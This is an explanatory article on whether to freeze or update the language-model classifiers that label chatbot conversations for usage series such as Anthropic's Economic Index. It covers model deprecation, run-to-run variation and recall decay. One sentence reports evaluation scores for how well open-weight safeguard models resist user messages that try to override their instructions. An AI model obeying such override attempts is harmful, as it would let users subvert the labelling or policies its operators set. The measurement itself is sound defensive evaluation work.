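# Freezing or updating the AI classifier behind a chatbot usage series

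## What a usage classifier is and which of its parts can change

A usage classifier is a language model, together with a prompt and a list of labels, that sorts chatbot conversations into kinds of use, such as coding, writing and personal advice. AI companies run these classifiers over samples of their users' conversations and publish the percentage of each kind. They use a model because no staff could read millions of messages a day, and because many of those messages contain private information. When a company repeats the exercise every few months, the percentages form a series, and people start to compare one edition with the next.

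Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, publishes one such series, the Economic Index. In the first edition, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) put 37.2% of the conversations they examined under computer and mathematical occupations. Economists want such figures because forecasts only estimate what AI could do in a job, and surveys record what people say they do. With usage data, Handa and colleagues could compare actual use with an earlier forecast that language models might affect at least 10% of the tasks of 80% of US workers. They found that people used Claude for at least 10% of the tasks in about 57% of occupations, though the comparison is rough because one figure counts workers and the other occupations.

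Usage data can give policymakers early warning, and Anthropic (2026) states in its March report that the Index is meant to give researchers and policymakers time to prepare. Other researchers use the same kind of data to study what people want from AI. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, found for instance that conversations in Japanese turn to elder care more often than conversations in general. Outsiders also treat the releases as a series. A package for the statistics language R, listed on R-universe, has a function that compares two releases of the Index. Such a comparison is useful only if the labelling stayed the same or the reader knows how a change in it affected the numbers.

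### From one conversation to a percentage

In an invented example, a woman who runs a bakery asks Claude why a formula in her staff rota returns an error. Claude suggests a correction, she pastes in the new error message, and the second correction works.

Under the procedure of Handa and colleagues, her conversation must first be in the sample of one million conversations from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, dated 16 to 23 December 2024. A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then receives the transcript and must answer yes or no to one question, whether the conversation possibly involves an occupational task. A no would exclude the bakery conversation from the figures, but the answer here is presumably yes.

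The next part is the label set, O*NET, which is the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. Its 19,530 task statements were more text than the model could take in at once, so Handa and colleagues had Claude arrange them into a tree, with 12 broad groups at the top, 474 narrower ones below them and the statements at the bottom. Claude works down the tree and picks one option at each level. The rota formula would go from computing in general, through programming and debugging, to the task of modifying software to correct errors. With a separate prompt, Claude also chooses among five patterns of collaboration. The baker kept feeding error messages back, so her conversation is a "feedback loop", which counts as automation.

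The remaining steps are arithmetic. The conversation adds one to the count for its task. Many O*NET tasks belong to several occupations, so each occupation gets an equal fraction of the conversation, such as a quarter if there are four. To protect privacy, Handa and colleagues leave out any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. They then add up the occupations in each category and calculate the category's share of the total. The baker's conversation counts toward the share for computer and mathematical occupations because the label describes the task, not the user's job.

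The same method can be used to answer other questions. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) asked Claude fixed questions about each transcript, including whether the use was for work, coursework or personal purposes. In their November 2025 sample, the baker's task alone (modifying software to correct errors) made up 6% of Claude.ai use.

### Lists made beforehand and clusters made afterwards

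Labelling against O*NET is top-down because somebody settles the list before the model reads any conversations. Bottom-up methods form groups from the conversations themselves. Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues built at Anthropic, works this way. For each conversation, Claude 3 Haiku summarizes what the user asked for in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details. A second model converts the summary into 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then divides the summaries into k groups, where the analyst sets k. Claude 3.5 Sonnet names each group using 50 summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside, and further rounds gather the groups into broader ones. The baker's conversation might end up in a group named "fix spreadsheet formulas for small businesses".

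Clustering can reveal kinds of use that nobody thought to list. Tamkin and colleagues found one cluster in which Claude acted as game master for tabletop role-playing games and another about dream interpretation, neither of which has an obvious place in a list of occupations. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that O*NET is static and cannot include tasks that AI creates, and they look to Clio to identify those tasks.

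Results from different runs of Clio are hard to compare because each run produces a different list of clusters. Tamkin and colleagues vary the number of clusters with the number of conversations, and they warn that several clusters may describe the same behaviour. If a cluster on spreadsheet formulas doubles in size between spring and autumn, users may have asked for more formulas, or the autumn run may have merged two clusters that the spring run kept separate.

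Handa and colleagues checked how well the two approaches agree by assigning whole Clio clusters, instead of single conversations, to O*NET tasks. The correlation between the two sets of shares was at least 0.95 for broad occupational categories, at least 0.70 for single occupations and at least 0.47 for single tasks. The cluster run covered mostly earlier weeks and skipped the occupational screen, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the method. The lower agreement for narrower categories is still informative, because O*NET contains many near-duplicate tasks, such as two differently worded statements about finding the source of a computer fault. A small change in procedure can move a conversation from one to the other while leaving it in the same broad category. A series of broad categories should therefore be less affected by a change of classifier than a series of single tasks.

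### The parts that can change

Imagine running one stored conversation through the procedure twice, with a single part altered. If the label can come out differently, that part belongs to the classifier. If the part only decides which conversations get in, it belongs to the population measured. Five parts fall on the classifier's side:

- The model, down to its dated version. Handa and colleagues screened conversations with the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku dated 22 October 2024. Another version under the same product name may answer differently, and providers retire old versions, so this part can change against the wishes of the people who run the series.
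- The prompt, including any examples in it and any permission to abstain. The prompt for collaboration patterns contains an instruction to use "None" liberally. Without that sentence more conversations would land in the five patterns.
- The label set. A new label draws conversations away from its neighbours. In a tree the upper levels matter too: a team that rebuilt the 12 and 474 groups from the very same O*NET statements would give the model different turnings to choose from.
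- The text shown to the model. This may be the whole transcript or a summary, and somebody has to decide what to do with images, tool calls and hidden instructions. When Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand, 96% were accurate, and the main fault was that summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests. A classifier that works from summaries cannot label what they omit.
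- The settings. One is temperature, which governs how much randomness enters the model's answers; Clio's summaries use a low value, 0.2. Others are the order of the options and the number of labels that a conversation may receive.

The yes-or-no screen also belongs to the classifier, although it decides what gets in, because its answer is itself a model's label.

The population is defined by the products, the kinds of customer, the dates and the rule for drawing conversations. Changing any of these can move a published share even if the classifier stays the same. Anthropic (2026) found in its June report that personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, and that on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Results from a one-week sample therefore depend heavily on the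 week chosen. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decides on its own, sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, scored 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork, a newer product for longer tasks. Adding Claude Code to a series that had covered only chat would raise the average without any user delegating more.

The rule for drawing the sample is easy to overlook, and Tamkin and colleagues used two. In some analyses they sampled conversations directly, so each had an equal chance of selection. In others they sampled Claude's individual replies and kept one per conversation, which made long conversations more likely to be selected.

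Some changes affect both the population and the classifier. When a chatbot gains the ability to create files, people bring it different work, and the team must decide how to present those files to the classifier. The counting rules, such as the minimum of 15 conversations or the equal split among occupations, apply after labelling and belong to neither. Changing them changes the published shares even if every label stays the same.

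### What labelling errors do to a trend

Suppose that people read 1,000 conversations and find that 200 are about debugging. A classifier then labels the same 1,000, with these invented results:

| | Labelled "debugging" | Labelled as another kind | Labelled "none" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly debugging | 160 | 25 | 15 | 200 |
| Truly something else | 30 | 740 | 30 | 800 |
| Total | 190 | 765 | 45 | 1,000 |

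Recall is the share of true debugging conversations that the classifier labels as debugging. Here it labels 160 of 200, so recall is 80%. A false positive is a conversation wrongly labeled as debugging. There are 30 among the 800 conversations about other things, a false-positive rate of 3.75%. The residual category, here "none", is the label for conversations that fit no other, and it contains 45 conversations.

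Both kinds of error have occurred in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which look for harmful use. According to Tamkin and colleagues, the classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures as harmful, a false positive, and often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, which lowers recall.

Of the 40 debugging conversations that the invented classifier missed, only 15 were labelled "none". The other 25 got a wrong label, where nobody is likely to look for them. The split between "none" and wrong labels depends on the prompt. In the O*NET step of Handa and colleagues, Claude must pick one of the options, so it has to assign an unfamiliar task that has passed the screen to the nearest familiar one. A small residual category is therefore weak evidence that a label set is complete. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its new classifier of outputs, with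 more than 30 categories, identified an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. That figure measures coverage, so conversations put in the wrong category also count towards it.

Hand checks leave a similar gap. Handa and colleagues reviewed 150 conversations and judged 86% of the O*NET labels acceptable, a decent result with so many possible labels. But that average doesn't measure recall for any one kind of use, and a sample this small might not include a new kind that is still rare.

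Anyone who runs a usage series has to choose between two faults. A frozen classifier, with its model version, prompt, label set and settings all held constant, removes one source of spurious change but may miss new uses. An updated classifier can pick up the new uses, but it adds a change of its own, and readers cannot tell that change from a change in behaviour unless somebody measures it. The size of either fault follows from a short formula:

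measured share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

For the table this gives 0.80 × 20% + 0.0375 × 80% = 19%, close to the true 20% because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If debugging grows from 20% to 30% of conversations while recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, the frozen classifier gives 26.6%. The measured rise is 7.6 points rather than the true 10, but the direction is right, and the classifier would shrink any other rise or fall in the same proportion.

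Suppose instead that the added conversations look different, perhaps because people now paste in whole programs instead of a few lines, and that recall across all debugging conversations falls to 60%. The measured share then rises by only 1.6 points, to 20.6%, even though actual use rose by half. Freezing the classifier does not prevent this error, because it comes from a change in the conversations.

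Updating the classifier can cause the opposite error. A new classifier with 90% recall and the same false-positive rate would label 21% of the original 1,000 conversations as debugging. If the company published 19% in spring with the old classifier and 21% in autumn with the new one, debugging would appear to grow by two points even though users' behavior had not changed.

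## Keeping a classifier fixed: snapshots, retirement dates and open weights

If the company in that example had used its spring classifier again in autumn, it would have published 19% both times, and readers would have correctly concluded that debugging had not grown. The main argument for freezing a classifier is that any difference between two editions must then come from the conversations or from how the company sampled them. The 19% figure is still one point too low, but the error is the same in both editions, so the comparison is sound.

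Changing the model alone can change results substantially. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading models score the same work tasks for exposure to AI, using the same rubric. The highest average score was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models fell as low as 57%. The county-level economic effect they estimated from these scores was negative and statistically significant with one model's scores, but positive and insignificant with another's. Scoring exposure takes judgement, and models probably agree more often about whether a conversation concerns debugging. Still, a usage series that switched models without telling its readers could introduce the same kind of error, and readers would have no way to detect it.

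A fixed classifier also lets other people repeat the work. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, call a result replicable if the same data, code and model produce it again. They call it robust if a different model gives similar findings on the same data, and reproducible if the same model gives similar findings on new data. Some disciplines swap the meanings of "replicable" and "reproducible". Freezing makes a usage figure replicable in principle, but outsiders rarely have access to the private conversations behind it. If the company publishes its prompt and label set and uses a model that others can run, they can at least test the classifier on their own conversations and see where it goes wrong.

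A frozen classifier misses more new uses over time. Freezing is also harder than it sounds, because someone else usually owns the most important part of the classifier.

### Pinning each part

To pin a classifier, a team fixes and records every part of it, starting with the model's name, so that the next run uses the same parts. OpenAI lists two snapshots of GPT-4o, dated 6 August and 20 November 2024. A team that records only "GPT-4o" cannot tell later which snapshot labelled its data, and if its code requests the product name, the provider chooses which snapshot to use. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that OpenAI silently updates the models behind names containing "latest". The team should request a dated snapshot and save the model name returned with each answer.

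Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists older models under dated names, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and newer ones under undated names, such as claude-sonnet-5-5. An undated name does not show whether the provider may change the model behind it, so the team has to check the documentation before relying on one.

A team should keep the prompt, its examples and the label set in its own files, including the upper levels if the labels form a tree. OpenAI used to store prompts for its customers and offered tools for testing models, but in June 2026 it announced that both services would close on 30 November. A team that kept its only copy of a prompt there had to move it or lose part of its classifier.

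Providers can also remove settings. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the 21 October 2026 version of its API. Under earlier versions, Claude 4.7 and later models already rejected any value except the default. Clio's summaries depend on a low temperature, so nobody could move that procedure to one of the newer Claude models without changing the temperature. A team that stays with an older model also has to pin the API version.

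People often forget the parsing code, which turns the model's answer into a label. If the model usually answers "debugging" but sometimes "debugging code", a program that accepts only exact matches will count the second answer as "none", while a more lenient one will count it as "debugging". A programmer who tidies up this code between editions can therefore change the shares of both labels even if the model stays the same. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend specifying the answer format in the prompt, which makes such cases rarer.

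These steps fix the inputs, but they do not prove that the classifier still behaves as it did. To check this, the team needs to run the classifier on the same test conversations, perhaps 1,000, in every period. Social scientists check human coders similarly, by having one person code the same texts several times, and *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to repeated runs of a model.

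Some labels will differ between runs even when the classifier hasn't changed, so the team should run the test set several times at the start to measure this variation. If 2% of labels usually differ from one run to the next, a test set of 1,000 conversations will have about 20 differences, and chance alone would seldom take the count below 11 or above 29. If 40 labels differ in the next period, the classifier has probably changed.

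The direction of the changes also matters. If 12 conversations leave "debugging" and 8 join it, the share falls by 0.4 points. The standard error is √20 / 1,000, or about 0.45 points, so that fall could easily be due to chance. If all 20 leave, the share falls by 2 points, which is too much to plausibly be due to chance.

Real conversations are hard to keep in a permanent test set because users may delete them or the company may have promised to. Donated or invented conversations avoid this problem, though they may be easier to label than real ones. The team should save the model's full answers on the test set as well as the labels, because once the provider retires the model, those answers are the best remaining evidence of how the classifier behaved.

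### How long a hosted model lasts

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so a snapshot of it is available only for as long as the provider chooses to run it. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in proportion to their number, and the company retires old models to make room for new ones.

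The table covers models that have labelled or summarised conversations for the main usage studies. The dates come from the two companies' own lists. Each model's lifetime runs from the date in its snapshot name to its retirement date.

| Model | Notice given | Retirement | Days of notice | Lifetime in months | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 19 Feb 2026 | 20 Apr 2026 | 60 | 25 | Retired |
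| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 Dec 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 62 | 16 | Retired |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 28 Oct 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 114 | 12 | Retired |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 Apr 2026 | 15 Jun 2026 | 62 | 13 | Retired |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 61 | 14 | Retired |
| GPT-5-mini | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 183 | 16 | Deprecated |
| GPT-4o | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 92 | 29 (August version), 26 (November version) | Deprecated |

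Model status is as of 3 December 2026 for Claude and 18 November for OpenAI. Anthropic has retired every Claude model in the table, including the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Handa and colleagues used to screen conversations for the first Economic Index, so outside researchers can no longer repeat that screen through Anthropic's own platforms. The three Sonnet models lasted 12 to 14 months, long enough for four or five quarterly editions if the team adopts the model on release.

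Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models and has usually given only slightly more. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, while preview models may get as little as two weeks. But OpenAI gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it has not said whether either applied.

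Short notice is a particular problem for a series that appears twice a year. A team might have used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify conversations in March 2026 and planned to do so again in September. Anthropic announced the model's retirement on 14 April and retired it on 15 June, both between the two runs. Unless someone on the team was watching for notices, the team would have lost the old classifier before it could compare it with a replacement.

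A team can partly plan for retirements because Anthropic publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each active model, such as 28 September 2027 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 7 October 2027 for Claude Haiku 5.5. A model can remain available after that date. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still active in early December 2026, although its date was 15 October. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud set their own schedules for Claude models, so a snapshot may last longer there. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model running for one customer after its general shutdown.

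Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one's own examples, does not help if the model is hosted. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with the models they come from. It is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs after 6 January 2027. A team that built its classifier this way will have to rebuild it another way.

Researchers will notice when a model is retired, because a request to a retired Claude model returns an error and the run stops. But when a provider changes the model behind a product name, the run finishes normally, and a shift in the percentages may be the only sign of the change.

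### What Anthropic's preserved weights give outsiders

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and nobody can run the model without them. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, which could include an unreleased model used to label conversations.

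Anthropic can therefore still rerun an old classifier or make it available to others, but outside researchers have no right of access. In the same commitment, Anthropic said only that it was exploring ways to keep selected models public after retirement, and it acknowledged that researchers lose models they need for "ongoing and comparative studies". A researcher who doubts a published figure from 2025 would have to ask Anthropic to rerun the model.

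Claude Opus 3 is an exception. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026, but according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying Claude.ai users can still choose it and others can request API access. Anthropic intends to grant those requests liberally. It chose Opus 3 because the model was interesting to study and many users were attached to its character, and it made no commitment to do the same for later models. A small model that does routine labelling is unlikely to attract such attachment.

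### Storing an open-weight classifier

A team that uses an open-weight model has its own copy, which no provider can retire. Saving the weights alone is not enough to keep that copy usable.

The team has to keep the tokenizer with the weights, along with the template that separates its instructions from the transcript. The tokenizer cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number, so a different tokenizer would feed the model different numbers for the same conversation. Changing the numerical precision also changes the classifier, even if the model's name stays the same. A model with 20 billion parameters takes up 40 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 10 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller file is cheaper to run, but every parameter in it has been rounded, and some labels will change as a result.

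A team also needs to keep the inference software, the program that loads the weights and computes the answers. It can save this software in a container, a file that packages a program with the other software it needs. A container doesn't preserve the hardware, though, and the old software may not run on graphics processors (GPUs) sold years later. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera advise researchers to report where and when they downloaded a model. A checksum, a short code computed from the model file, will show whether the file has changed since then.

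A record of the model's name alone is not enough, because some models have settings that can change their results. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model for classifying text, can run at low, medium or high reasoning effort, which controls how much it reasons before it answers. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the smaller version's average score on translated exam questions rose from 72.2% at low effort to 76.8% at high effort, though this test did not involve classification.

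Even with all this in place, the same weights can give different labels. Angermeir et al. (2025) describe differing outputs for identical queries as a key characteristic of language models. One cause is deliberate randomness. For each piece of its answer, the model computes a probability for every option, and when the temperature setting is above zero, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A label with a 70% probability will come up about seven times in ten. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable option. Above zero, the draws can be made repeatable by fixing the seed, which is the starting number for the random draws.

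The other cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. A computer that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two fours first, it would get 1,008 and round that to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits but have the same problem, and the order in which they add can depend on the type of GPU, the software and the number of conversations they process at once.

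These differences are tiny and affect a label only if two options are almost tied. Near-ties will be more common among near-duplicate O*NET tasks than among broad categories. Labels are also more likely to change with models that reason at length before answering, because one different word early on can change the rest of the reasoning. Hosted models have the same two sources of variation, but the provider controls the hardware and the customer cannot inspect it.

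### How much labels vary from run to run

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe a test by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) of how well language-model annotation replicates. Barrie and colleagues gave the same model the same labelling tasks repeatedly over several months. Separately, they repeated one task many times and averaged the output. Results varied substantially in both procedures, enough to affect the estimates and statistical significance of later analyses. They also found sizeable differences between models and versions.

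Timoneda and Vallejo Vera compared language models with crowd workers over repeated rounds of labelling. The models varied more from round to round than the workers did, except for an open-weight Llama model installed on the researchers' own machines, which varied less. The researchers report the direction of these differences but not their size.

They also think the comparison is uneven, because it sets several models against a single pool of workers, and several pools would presumably have varied more. For somebody running a series with one model, that objection matters less than the result for Llama. The locally installed model was the steadiest of all, which supports Barrie, Palmer and Spirling's own recommendation to use open-weight models.

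More recent models can be very steady. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ran Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, three times on a set of political advertisements and obtained F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The three scores differ by no more than 0.002, but all are poor. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that a stable measure can still be systematically biased.

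Nor does a steady F1 guarantee a steady percentage. Take 1,000 conversations, of which 200 are truly about debugging. In one run the classifier labels 200 conversations as debugging and is right about 160. In another it labels 225 and is right about 170. F1 is twice the number of correct labels divided by the sum of the true and the labelled cases:

first run: 2 × 160 ÷ (200 + 200) = 0.80

second run: 2 × 170 ÷ (200 + 225) = 0.80

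The accuracy score is identical, but the published share would rise from 20% to 22.5%. A team checking its frozen classifier should therefore compare the shares and individual labels as well as the accuracy score.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose that researchers run the task several times, report the average and the spread, and count a replication as successful if it falls within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations. For the Gemma scores, two standard deviations would give a range of about 0.511 to 0.515, although three runs are too few to estimate the spread reliably.

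This variation distorts a usage series less if it is random. Suppose 2% of labels, or 20,000, change between runs in a sample of one million conversations. If conversations are as likely to move into "debugging" as out of it, the gains and losses nearly cancel, and the category's share typically moves by about 0.014 percentage points, even if every change involves debugging. If all 20,000 move out, the share falls by two points. Random variation is negligible in the large categories of a large sample, but it can still push a rare task below a publication threshold, such as the 15 conversations that Handa and colleagues required. It also matters more to researchers who use individual labels in a statistical model.

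Some teams use more than one model to reduce errors. Cheng et al. (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, sent items that a model labelled with low confidence to auxiliary models, and found that combining models improves the labels in some circumstances and may make them worse in others. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera explain that combining models can correct errors if the models err on different texts, but doesn't help if they all err on the same ones. Using several models also makes a series harder to freeze. The classifier then includes every model and the rule for combining their answers, so it can no longer be run unchanged once any one model is retired. A group of models is much easier to freeze if all of them are open-weight.

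### Accuracy, cost and privacy of open weights

A team that moves from a hosted model to an open-weight one may lose some accuracy. OpenAI's evaluation of gpt-oss-safeguard allows a direct comparison with gpt-oss, the general open-weight model it derives from, and gpt-5-thinking, a proprietary OpenAI model of the time. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to label text according to a written policy, which is close to what a usage classifier does with a list of definitions. It released the model in two sizes under a licence that permits copying and modification.

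| Model | All policies correct, internal test | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b (open) | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (open) | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (open) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking (proprietary) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

In the internal test, a model got credit only if it was right about every policy at once, which explains the low scores. With five independent questions and 90% accuracy on each, a classifier would get all five right only 59% of the time. The specialised open models scored slightly higher than the proprietary model, while the general open models scored more than ten points below the proprietary model. The proprietary model scored one to two points higher than the specialised ones on ToxicChat, which most resembles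 usage data because it consists of real user queries to a chatbot.

OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, and the labels concern harmful content, not kinds of use. The results make it plausible that an open-weight model can classify usage, but a team would have to test that on its own categories. The comparison is also a year old. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, but anyone who downloaded gpt-oss-safeguard can keep using it.

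The same evaluation found that the open models scored much lower in some languages. On the exam questions, at medium effort, the larger version got 84.7% in Spanish and 58.3% in Yoruba. The open models were also worse at resisting user messages that tried to override their instructions. The two versions scored 0.73 and 0.51 out of 1, against 0.78 and 0.64 for the general models. Both tests took place in a chat setting, but they suggest checking a usage classifier's accuracy by language and on transcripts that contain commands. OpenAI adds that the model's written reasoning may refer to policies that nobody gave it, so a stored explanation is not a reliable record of why a conversation got its label.

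OpenAI recommends these models for subtle subjects, for teams with few labelled examples and for tasks where speed matters less than quality. A usage report that appears every few months fits that description fairly well. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, by OpenAI and ROOST, an organisation that helped prepare the release, covers how to write a policy and how long to make it. The models read only text, so images in a conversation would need separate treatment.

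A team with plenty of labelled data could instead train its own classifier. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reads a policy. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report that RoBERTa, a small open model that researchers train on examples instead of prompting, still beats much larger models on many annotation tasks with shorter texts. It also gives the same label every time in a fixed software environment. But people have to label the examples by hand, and every new category requires more of them. The team would probably have to summarise long transcripts first, which would bring a second model back into the classifier.

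Computing costs are modest for a sample. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera paid between $0.50 and $1.50 an hour to rent GPUs for the models and tasks they tested. They found that models of 20 to 40 billion parameters often perform well at a reasonable price, and that models above 70 billion are expensive to run and often no better at the task. If we assume that one GPU labels two conversations a second, a million conversations would take about 139 hours and cost roughly $70 to $210 at those rental prices. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow to apply to everything on a large platform, and it uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what its internal version examines. A usage series can draw a random sample instead, which avoids adding another model that must stay fixed.

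An open-weight model helps an outside researcher protect privacy, because the conversations never have to leave the researcher's own machines. An AI company with a working system may have to repeat more of its privacy checks if it switches to one. A privacy review of Clio, for instance, partly tests how well Claude 3 Haiku kept identifying details out of the summaries. If the company replaces Haiku with an open-weight model, its reviewers have to test the summaries again before anyone outside the system sees them.

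## Checking whether a fixed classifier still recognises new uses

Even a perfectly preserved classifier can miss more over time, as the debugging example showed, because people bring the chatbot different conversations. The formula from that example links such errors to the published share:

measured share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Recall and the false-positive rate are averages over whatever conversations the classifier happens to label, so a new mix can change both.

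Suppose coding makes up 20% of conversations and the classifier's recall is 0.9. Ignoring false positives, the series shows 18%. Then people start handing over whole projects instead of asking about a few lines, and this new form of coding adds 10 percentage points to coding's true share. The classifier recognises only three in ten of the new conversations.

before: 20% × 0.9 = 18%

after: 20% × 0.9 + 10% × 0.3 = 21%

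Coding's true share has risen from 20% to 30%, but the series shows a rise of only 3 points. Recall for coding as a whole has dropped from 90% to 70%, although the classifier handles the old form exactly as before. The other 7 points of growth are counted in other categories, because every conversation gets some label. If they all went to "writing", and actual writing had not changed, the series would show writing up by 7 points and coding up by 3, and readers would conclude that writing was growing faster.

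A larger sample would not help. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. A language model labels a new sample every day, and the same formula links its labels to the true share. They write that more labels do not make the figure more trustworthy when labelling quality is the weak point.

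For rare categories, false positives matter more than recall. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, 0.1% of views are violations and the false-positive rate is also 0.1%, so about half of what the model flags is a mistake. If a chatbot use that rare doubled, and the classifier had a recall of 0.9 and the same false-positive rate, the measured share would rise by only about half, from about 0.19% to 0.28%.

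The formula can also be turned round to estimate the true share:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. With the current recall of 0.7, it turns the 21% back into 30%. With the recall of 0.9 that the team measured before the new form appeared, it gives only 23.3%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to labels from GPT-5.4, lists the assumption of constant error rates among its limitations. The correction also fails if the classifier finds nothing, because, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out, no reweighting can recover the true figure from a reading of zero. A team therefore needs a recent estimate of recall, and it helps to know why recall has fallen.

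### Three reasons for missing a new use

Sometimes a new use fits none of the classifier's labels. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted messages into 24 categories, including programming, translation, "other" and "unclear". None of the specific categories clearly applies to a request that a chatbot open a restaurant's website and book a table. The nearest may be "purchasable products", which covers inquiries about things for sale, and a model might well choose it. A better model would still have to choose from the same categories. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), on text classification in social science, argues that neither a more accurate model nor a statistical correction can remove bias that comes from an incomplete codebook.

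A label's boundary can also be unclear. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) examined 34 test sets on which a model without task-specific training did worse than the original paper's method. Among the causes, it lists conventions that the human annotators followed but the question did not state. New uses often raise boundary questions that nobody had to settle before, such as whether an agent that repairs a spreadsheet is programming or analysing data.

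In other cases a label fits, but the model does not recognise the product, term or practice in the conversation. A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, which does not change for a frozen classifier. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) dated new Korean words and tested 21 models on them. The table gives average accuracy on words from before and after each model's cutoff.

| Task | Proprietary, before | Proprietary, after | Open-weight, before | Open-weight, after |
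|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the word, given alone | 34.7% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| Define it, given one example sentence | 51.7% | 31.2% | 31.4% | 15.3% |
| Choose the right word for a gap, from four | 91.1% | 83.3% | 76.5% | 59.8% |

A usage classifier also chooses from a list and usually has more than one sentence of context, so the last row is probably the best guide. It suggests a modest loss for the proprietary models and a larger one for the open-weight models, most of which were small. The loss will be larger for short conversations, which give less context. Familiar words with new meanings cause a separate problem. *NEO-BENCH* (2024) found that models translated such words literally. Similarly, a classifier whose training data didn't include the code editor Cursor might classify a question about it as a mouse problem.

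The third reason is that the conversation has a new structure. Chatterji and colleagues gave their classifier the message to be labelled and the ten messages before it, and cut each one at 5,000 characters because long inputs can make classification quality less consistent. That is enough for most chats. But suppose a user asks an agent for a market study, the agent spends sixty steps writing scripts to collect prices, and the user then writes "fine, carry on". The last ten messages contain only code, so the classifier will probably label the message "programming". A suitable label exists and the terms are all familiar, but the classifier never received the original request. Anthropic's Index now covers agent sessions from Claude Code and Cowork, so this is already a practical problem.

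### How fast recall can fall

Most research on ageing models covers tasks other than labelling chatbot use, so it can show that recall may fall but not by how much in a particular series.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tested how well models predict texts from years before and after their training data. The models did best on nearby years and worse as the gap grew, and performance fell more steeply for later texts than for earlier ones. A frozen classifier always has to label texts later than its training data, although labelling text is not the same as predicting it. A more capable model does not necessarily stay accurate for longer. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) reports that experiments by Zhu et al. found that newer models often lose accuracy faster on tasks about the future.

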